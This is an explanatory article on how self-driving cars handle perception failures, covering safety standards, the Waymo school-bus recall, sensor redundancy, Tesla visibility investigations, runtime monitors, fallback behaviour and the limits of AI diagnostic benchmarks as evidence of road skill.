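Several standards cover how developers should deal with hazards that nobody has thought of. The first three below are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

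ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and a correctly installed network misidentify a child as a box. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For example, a child behind a carton is a known hazard once an engineer has recorded it. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and give evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard does not set a single acceptable error rate for all systems.

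UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and since revised, requires a safety case. It lists many hazards and weaknesses that the safety case has to address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also requires the developer to keep checking the safety case's assumptions after release. For example, if the safety case assumes that the cars detect children at the kerb from at least 30 metres away, the developer needs a measurement that would show when this stops being true.

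ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends safety engineering to the training data. A developer whose cars must recognise crouching children should specify that the data include such children, check that the data do, and test the trained network on them separately. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO must review within a few years.

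In 2020 the United Nations adopted a regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers a narrow form of motorway driving. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote by its parent body scheduled for that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to present a safety case, show that it manages safety properly across the company, pass tests and report safety problems after release. Countries that apply such a regulation can refuse to approve a vehicle. In the United States, no federal agency approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road.

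These documents make it harder for a company to ignore unknown hazards. They don't remove the statistical problem, because an assessor can check that a company searched carefully but not that it found every hazard. All of them therefore depend partly on monitoring after release.

### The school-bus recall

The clearest public example of such monitoring began with a school bus in Atlanta. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and it has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

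According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo filled in, the fault was in prediction and planning, not in recognising the bus or its signals. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, a car that had detected a school bus and was waiting for it sometimes concluded that it was in the bus's way, and moved off to make room.

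| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | First release of the software with the new prediction method |
| 22 September 2025 | First known incident, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to release an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
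| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Through monitoring, Waymo's engineers noticed an increase in these incidents, traced it to a cause and changed the software. But eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, while the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo counted 12 related citations and no collisions. The features that made the cars give way to buses had not caused this behaviour earlier, so the case also shows that an update to one part of the software can make another part behave wrongly.

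Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fix sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had already told Waymo that five incidents happened after the company promised an update would solve the problem.

The incident of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove on. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the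 bus, and nobody was hurt.

In this incident, the remote worker made the recognition error, not the car's software. The car's question to the worker suggests that the software could not classify the signals with confidence, and the software then accepted the worker's wrong answer while the stop arms were still extended. The NTSB has not published a probable cause. A better classifier might have prevented the incident by making the question unnecessary, but so might a better view for the worker or a rule that the car must stay stopped while a stop arm is extended.

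In November 2026 NHTSA announced that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. According to Claims Journal, the new query covers 2,895 cars, and the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Until NHTSA reports on those causes, it is too early to call the later incidents recognition errors or to assume that they all repeat the original fault.

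The finding shows that the cars kept passing buses illegally after the fix, but the fix may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Most incidents would then have happened after the fix even if the rate had not changed. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters with stopped school buses in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that even the total number of incidents is confidential.

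The same post quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it.

Waymo sometimes names failed recognition as a possible cause in its reports to NHTSA. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, the company stated that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, "and/or" because they failed to recognise the zone. This wording does not show how many of the errors were failures of recognition.

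Outsiders could challenge Waymo's account of the school bus incidents because they had their own recordings. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph any vehicle passing the stop arm, and the Austin district documented 19 violations. No such record exists when a car fails to recognise a child who stays at the kerb.

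## More sensors, monitors and fallback behaviour

No amount of testing can show that a perception system never misses a child, so engineers also design the car to cope when it does. They add extra sensors in case one fails, programs that flag likely errors, and rules for how to drive when the software's output is uncertain. How much these measures help depends largely on whether they fail at the same time as the system they back up.

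### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar, each with its own detection software, and slows down if either one detects a child. Each misses 1 child in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given child is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the lidar. Those shared misses alone affect 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 children in a million. The other misses still coincide by chance about once in a million, so the joint rate is about 11 in a million. In general, if each sensor misses a share p of children and a fraction β of those misses have a shared cause, the joint rate is

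βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The table uses p = 1 in 1,000 and assumes that a shared cause blinds every sensor on the car.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two sensors, per million | Missed by all of three sensors, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

At 1%, how the sensors fail matters more than how many there are. A third sensor with the same weakness reduces the joint rate only from 11 to 10 in a million, while one that the shared cause doesn't affect would reduce it to about 1 in 90 million.

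β is hard to measure. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 300 camera misses, with no lidar miss among them, to show with 95% confidence that β is at most 1%. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters with children, that would take about 300,000 encounters. Engineers also can't find every miss by comparing the camera with the lidar, because the two agree when both miss a child.

Slowing whenever either sensor detects a child also increases false alarms. If each sensor independently mistakes 1 box in 100 for a child, the car slows for about 2 boxes in 100. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut that to 1 box in 10,000, but the car would then miss about 2 children in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Real fusion software weighs the sensors against each other, and its errors depend on how well it does so.

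### What a camera and a lidar have in common

Cameras and lidars need light to travel from the child to the car, so road spray or thick smoke can affect both. Radar is less affected but too coarse to tell a child from a box.

The camera and lidar software can share weaknesses even in clear air. Engineers often train both networks on recordings of the same streets, so if those recordings contain few crouching children, neither network gets much training on them. A small child also covers fewer pixels and returns fewer lidar points than an adult, and a child in a box costume has both the colour and the shape of a box. If the fusion software discards a correct detection, adding more sensors upstream may not help. An attacker can also design an object to defeat both sensors, as with the traffic cone designed to defeat a camera and a lidar together.

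Zoox's robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, but one still drove into a smoky fire scene on 20 June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filled in, heavy smoke hid the scene and nobody had put cones around it. The empty car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries.

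Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its cars because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox left the field for the cause of the defect blank on the form it first sent to NHTSA on 8 July, and again on 16 July. The smoke may have blinded the sensors, the software may have registered the smoke and treated it as harmless, or the planner may have responded badly. The only clue is that the update, released on 15 July, "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to smoke, so the software could apparently already do this to some extent, but not well enough.

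Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, so the recall is little help in estimating how often smoke causes problems. Having several types of sensor did not keep the car out of the smoke. The fix also has to avoid making cars brake for harmless vapour, as the shuttle for elderly and disabled passengers repeatedly did for steam from manholes.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and has relied on cameras since. Newer software also ignores the radar in older cars that have it, according to InsideEVs.

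Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the decision by arguing that radar made the overall picture worse. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone were likely to be safer than cameras with ordinary radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* contrasts the critics' case with his other argument, that people drive with eyes and neural nets.

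Noise from an extra sensor is a serious concern. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to favour one of them. If it acts on a false radar echo from a bridge, the car brakes for nothing. If it usually favours the camera, the radar adds little when the two disagree. Perfect fusion software would never do worse with an extra sensor, because it could ignore the sensor whenever it was unhelpful, but no company has such software. Relying on cameras alone also need not cause constant phantom braking, since reports about the Teslas in NHTSA's closed investigation had almost stopped by 2026.

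Companies that use lidar say that each type of sensor provides something the others lack. Zoox (2025) says that in its test cars, lidar builds a live three-dimensional picture, radar reliably measures distance and speed, and cameras identify objects. A low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar, so a camera and a radar should miss fewer of the same objects than two cameras would. Tesla's cars have eight cameras with different views, but fog affects all of them.

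The two sides disagree less than the public argument suggests. Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, the remaining question is whether its benefit outweighs its cost and the extra errors from sensor fusion. Tesla has published no comparison that would settle this.

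Human drivers are good evidence that images can contain enough information to drive, but not that today's software extracts it. Humans also crash in fog and glare. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's can't isolate the effect of their different sensors, because the companies' cars also differ in their maps, remote staff and operating areas.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), since October 2024. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it. The investigation concerns software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras and warn the driver in time.

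NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

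Tesla began developing an update to the warning program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also says that a newer method of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem with glare.

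The agency upgraded the case that month to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it often decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars (NHTSA, 2026). The count of nine crashes, which is low for so many cars, may be incomplete because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

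In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of its contents. NHTSA has not said that radar or lidar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

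NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked how often the warning program was right and wrong, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility made the software miss more hazards. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about false braking. By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

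### Predicting a missed person

Tesla's warning program is a runtime monitor, a second program that flags likely errors in the perception system while the car drives. Many monitors look for unfamiliar images, but unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to errors, because a detector can miss a child on an ordinary street and work well on an unfamiliar street.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict the YOLOv8 detector's misses directly. The monitor uses DINO, a general vision model trained on unlabelled images. They ran the detector on 64,115 photographs of people from COCO, a standard collection of everyday pictures, and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They used 90% of the photographs to train the monitor and the rest to set its alarm threshold.

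For each new picture, the monitor takes the detector's internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. DINO separately converts the whole picture into 768 numbers. A small network combines the detector's features with DINO's output and reduces the result to a list of 64 numbers, a. It reduces DINO's output on its own to another list of 64 numbers, b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

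s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Training raises the score for pictures in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for the others. The monitor rejects any picture that scores below 0.843. The researchers chose this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe pictures.

If a picture scrambles either network's output, the design should raise an alarm by default, because two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles and so produce a low score.

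| Test pictures | People found, all pictures | People found, accepted pictures | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The monitor improves the figures by rejecting many of the pictures in which the detector missed someone. It does not find the missing people, and the car would need a safe way to respond to those rejections. The share of people missed in accepted pictures fell from 35.7% to 15.5% on everyday photographs, but only from 33.9% to 28.6% in bad weather. The six unfamiliar kinds include cartoons, sketches and tattoos as well as weather, so their average is a poor guide to performance on roads. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar pictures as well, which contradicts its own results.

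COCO contains few scenes like the view from a moving car, and a person counted as found only if the detector's confidence was at least 50%, so these aren't miss rates for a robotaxi. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames to save time, but they did not test how much delay the second model adds or whether an attacker could fool both models at once. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame is high for driving, as it was for the detectors of unfamiliar objects.

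Even an excellent monitor has its own error rate. If a detector misses 1 child in 1,000 and the monitor flags 99% of those misses, the car still gets no warning for 1 child in 100,000. To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 known misses, all of which the monitor flagged. Those misses take longer to collect as the detector improves.

The monitor and the detector can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. If YOLOv8 and DINO both represent a child in a box costume as a box, their outputs may match closely, and the monitor will accept the picture. DINO learned from different data, which should make this less common.

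### Slowing down, stopping or asking for help

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car has to respond without knowing whether there is a child. The gentlest response is to slow to a speed at which the car can stop within the distance it can perceive clearly. With a clear view of d metres, a delay of t seconds and braking at a, that speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With half a second's delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car can stop within a clear view of 10 metres from about 20 mph, and within 20 metres from about 30 mph. The car has to estimate that distance correctly, and in NHTSA's Tesla cases the software often failed to detect that its view had deteriorated. The calculation also covers only objects already in the lane, so the right speed may be lower beside a row of parked cars.

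Slowing down usually does little harm on a residential street, but on a freeway it creates a risk of being hit from behind. If fog cuts the clear view to 20 metres, 30 mph is slow enough to avoid what is ahead, but a lorry behind may be doing 65 mph.

Stopping completely is worse on a freeway. In October 2025 two Teslas stopped in freeway lanes, one in Arizona and one in Florida, and other vehicles hit them. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* says that a driver died in each crash and that driver assistance had reportedly been on within 30 seconds of impact. It isn't established why the cars stopped, so they may not have been responding cautiously to uncertainty, but the crashes show that stopping in a fast lane can be fatal.

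A stopped car can also block an ambulance or a fire hose. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers.

A car that has stopped must recognise what is around it before it moves off again, as the Cruise dragging showed. A rule of stopping whenever the software is unsure therefore makes the car do this more often. Zoox reported a related weakness in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*. Below 0.5 metres per second, its cars might fail to detect a person lying right beside them.

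In a car with a human driver, the software can hand over control if the driver is paying attention. In an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency said a disengaged driver may not step in when the car meets something its software can't handle. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. It can't hand over control to anyone in the car, so it has to respond to fog by itself or with remote help.

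Remote workers usually advise the car instead of driving it. Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer questions that the car sends them (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Zoox told Barmann that its "teleguidance" is not remote control (*Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, 2026).

A remote worker can often make sense of a scene that confuses the software, but not in the two seconds it might take a child at the kerb to get in front of the car, so remote help suits a car that has already stopped or is moving slowly. The worker can also make mistakes. In Austin, one wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

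A single cause can also disrupt remote help for many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

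If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the questions keep about eight workers busy, so a staff of 20 has plenty of spare capacity. If a power cut raises the rate to six questions per car, 6,000 questions arrive each hour and the 20 workers can answer only 2,400. After one hour, a new question has to wait an hour and a half.

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake or a fire. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. Freeing one might require moving another first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

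Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, brought the cars back to their depots in waves, and later began updating the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. The update should reduce how many questions the cars send to remote workers in the next blackout. Thick fog or wildfire smoke across a city could cause a similar rush, because thousands of cars could need help at the same time and the remote workers would be looking at the same obscured camera images.

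## Why skill at diagnosis or triage does not show skill on the road

By 2026, AI systems had outscored doctors in several published tests of diagnosis. Doctors need years of training for that work, while a toddler can tell another child from a cardboard box. It is tempting to conclude that software good enough for a hospital must be able to handle the brown object at the kerb. The argument has three premises:

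- AI systems match or beat doctors at diagnosis.
- Diagnosis is harder than telling a child from a box.
- A system that can do a harder task can also do an easier one.

The claim about doctors is well supported for the tests that researchers have run. Diagnosis is clearly harder than driving for people, but tasks don't rank in the same order of difficulty for software. The software also gets help in the medical tests that it wouldn't get on a street.

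### How well AI does at diagnosis

One of the best results comes from a test on 76 real cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's language model o1 with two experienced doctors. The model and each doctor listed likely diagnoses based on the written record at three stages, starting with triage, when staff first assess how urgently a patient needs care. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

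| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better doctor was largest at triage, when the least information was available and decisions were most urgent. That makes the result look relevant to a car with two seconds to decide. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

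Microsoft reported an even larger gap in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), medical models usually receive all the information about a patient at once, whereas Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, chooses questions and tests step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and must request each further finding from a "gatekeeper" model.

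MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the favoured diagnosis. The Chinese article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising and bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

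The system got 83% of the 304 cases right. General practitioners got 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. The comparison somewhat favors the system because specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 47-point gap between the system and general practitioners with reference material. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients.

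These results are also a better argument for road skill than the comparison with a toddler. o1 and GPT-5 are general-purpose models, not medical ones. Сизов (2026) reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from Microsoft's panel. If general ability improves diagnosis, it might improve recognition on the road too.

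### Narrow competence and transfer

Narrow competence is skill at one task under the conditions in which someone tested it. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. If S is a system's score at recognising children on the road, the transfer from medicine is

S(trained on medicine and roads) − S(trained on roads alone).

Training a network on diagnosis or triage can make it better or worse at recognizing objects on the road, or have no effect. None of the medical studies measured how well a network recognizes objects on the road, with or without medical training, so they contain no direct evidence of transfer to driving.

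Every doctor learned to recognise children long before medical school, so a medical degree is excellent evidence of that skill, and we don't need to test doctors for it separately. The same inference fails for software. A language model can learn cardiology from text without ever processing an image, just as a chess program can beat every grandmaster without being able to recognise a chessboard in a photograph. Computers often do well at tasks that adults find hard and badly at ones that small children find easy, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec.

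Driving also requires a much lower error rate than medicine. In the Boston test, o1 beat both doctors at triage although it failed to list the diagnosis in 25 of 76 cases. Doctors also make many errors: *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* (McDonough, 2024) gives error rates in radiology of around 4% for all images and up to 30% for abnormal ones. Software can therefore match medical experts with an error rate that would be disastrous on the road, where the braking rule allowed about 1 child in 100,000 objects classified as "harmless".

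The medical samples are also far too small to check a rate like that. If o1 had got all 76 cases right, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate at about 1 in 25. A perfect score on Microsoft's 304 cases would give a limit of about 1 in 100. Comparison with a toddler isn't a useful standard either, because a toddler who mistook one child in 100 for a box would seem normal.

### What a hospital provides

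In a medical test, the software usually gets a prepared input, a question, time to answer, a way to defer the decision, and a person who can catch its mistakes. It gets less of this help in emergency triage than in a written test, and almost none when driving on a residential street.

| | Written diagnosis test | Emergency triage | Object at the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Notes that clinicians wrote | The patient's account and a nurse's measurements | Raw sensor data |
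| Question | The likely diagnosis | How urgent the case is | Nobody asks one |
| Time | As long as the test allows | Usually minutes | Under two seconds |
| Response to doubt | Order another test | Ask more, or treat the case as urgent | Slow down |
| Who can catch an error | A doctor | Staff who see the patient later | Usually nobody |

The biggest difference is probably that the medical input had been prepared. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) objects that even the "limited information" at triage in the Boston study was clinical documentation, not the account of a patient who doesn't know which details matter. It also quotes Brodeur and colleagues on clinicians who "clean up" cases. That quotation is slightly unfair, because in the original it describes existing benchmarks, including several that the study used, and the emergency records were untidy. But the main objection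 is sound, because someone had already examined the patient and put the findings into words.

Arjun Manrai, a senior author on the Boston study, noted in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that the study used only text, whereas doctors also listen to patients and review X-rays and heart traces. The equivalent on the road would be giving the car a note that reads "child, about four, brown coat, standing at the kerb". Whoever wrote the note would already have recognised the child, which a self-driving car has to do itself.

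A model can take a minute over a written case without harming the patient, but a car at 25 mph covers 670 metres in that time. MAI-DxO can also order up to three tests in each round before it commits to a diagnosis. A car gets new data by driving closer, but at that speed it has 1.1 metres less in which to stop with every tenth of a second. Slowing down is its closest equivalent to ordering another test, because it gives the car more time.

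Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept for a second opinion. A doctor can ignore a bad second opinion. Rodman told Harvard Magazine that the results do not support companies that want to cut doctors out or minimise their supervision. The car on the residential street has no equivalent of the doctor, because a remote worker cannot step in within two seconds.

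One part of the Boston study tested something much closer to what matters on the road. Each of 18 teaching cases had a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, meaning dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider even if they are unlikely. The equivalent on the road is a child at the kerb. From the triage information, an early version of o1 named 92% of these diagnoses in the median case, but 62% or fewer in a quarter of cases. It did not do significantly better than an older model, senior doctors or trainees, though 18 cases are too few to rule out a real advantage.

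### Triage as the information arrives

Emergency triage resembles driving in that information arrives bit by bit, and the nurse has to choose between deciding now and waiting for more. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six language models under these conditions, asking them to rate urgency from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest).

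The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings using quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij.

Here O_ij is the share of cases with correct rating i and predicted rating j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. The weight w_ij is proportional to (i − j)², so rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as rating the patient as level 2. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

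With the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then replaced the records with 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient and asked for a rating at five points in each. Every model scored lower at all five points than it had with the written record, and including more of the conversation did not reliably improve the scores.

In another test, the models could choose when to commit to a rating. Most did so a quarter or half of the way through the turns after the first four. Three emergency clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, while the best model scored 0.295. The conversations therefore contained the missing information, but the models failed to use it.

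Deleting the first four turns, in which the patient explains the main complaint, changed the ratings throughout, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the probability p given to the correct rating typically fell by a factor of about two to six as the models received more evidence (the average surprisal, −ln p, rose by 0.74 to 1.82). Uber's software in Tempe also failed to combine evidence over time, because it kept discarding the woman's earlier positions.

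Microsoft's results suggest that this weakness can be avoided. Its researchers found that GPT-5 and o3 on their own sometimes stuck to a mistaken first impression, which the panel member who looks for flaws is meant to prevent. But a panel discussion takes time that a car doesn't have. The triage study is limited because language models wrote most of the conversations, and newer models may do better. The study still shows that a model can score well on a finished record and perform poorly while the facts are coming in.

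### When nobody asks about the hazard

Most tests of medical software specify in advance what the software should look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) examines how AI models handle a hazard that the question leaves out. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios and 36 driving scenarios as text. Each radiology scenario described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Each driving scenario described the vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road.

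Four language models received each scenario with three instructions. One was to report all significant findings or hazards. A focused instruction was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule or the status of the vehicle ahead, and a strict one was to report only that item. Two of the four models also judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard.

| Instruction | Hazard reported, radiology | Hazard reported, driving |
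|---|---|---|
| Open | About 100% | About 100% |
| Focused | 8% to 53% | 58% to 97% |
| Strict | 0% | 8% to 33% |

The strict results are the least informative, because a model told to mention nothing else might still report a hazard without that instruction. The focused results are more worrying. In a repeat of the radiology test, two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten but left out the life-threatening finding in about eight out of ten. A model can therefore score well on the question asked and still leave out something more serious.

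The effect was weaker for driving. Shin attributes this to the hazards, since a child entering the road stands out more than a subtle finding on a scan. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed. Working up a nodule in detail is a bigger task than reporting on the vehicle ahead, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The scenarios tested language models on text, not a car's perception system. The description already contained the words "a child", so the models only had to repeat them. A car's detector also receives no instruction to concentrate on the vehicle ahead. It can miss objects because of its training, its fixed list of classes or its score threshold, none of which this study tested. Shin suggests that systems built for specified hazards may under-report unfamiliar ones. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs its own experiment.

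Shin also tested images, mostly chest X-rays with a star or a faint disc pasted on. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but mentioned it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. People behave similarly. McDonough describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists counting lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla in the scan, even though it was about 48 times larger than the nodules.

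The omissions varied widely between models and could be fixed in at least one case. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the second radiology finding in 83% to 96% of cases despite narrow instructions, while GPT-5 never reported it in its valid answers. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second model that checked the first one's reports for omissions restored every missing finding. It also raised false alerts in 3 of the 24 scenarios that had no second finding. A radiologist could dismiss those alerts, but a car that reacted to one in eight harmless scenes would be unpleasant to ride in.

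### Skill that fails to transfer within medicine

A network's skill at diagnosis does not always carry over from one hospital to another. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on chest X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but is unrelated to what it is supposed to recognise.

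McDonough describes an early pneumonia model that relied on the marker technicians used to label the left side of an X-ray. The emergency department and the outpatient clinic used different markers, and emergency patients were more likely to have pneumonia. Suppose each department supplies 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia in the emergency department and 20 in the clinic. A rule that labels every X-ray with the emergency marker as pneumonia catches 300 of the 320 cases, or 94%, without using the image of the lungs. It also gives a false alarm for 42% of healthy patients. In a hospital that uses one marker for everybody, the rule can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it.

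A road detector could learn a similar shortcut. If most small children in its training images are holding an adult's hand, the network may partly rely on the adult to recognise the child. A child alone beside a carton would then be harder to recognise, and an average score on images like those used in training would not reveal the problem.

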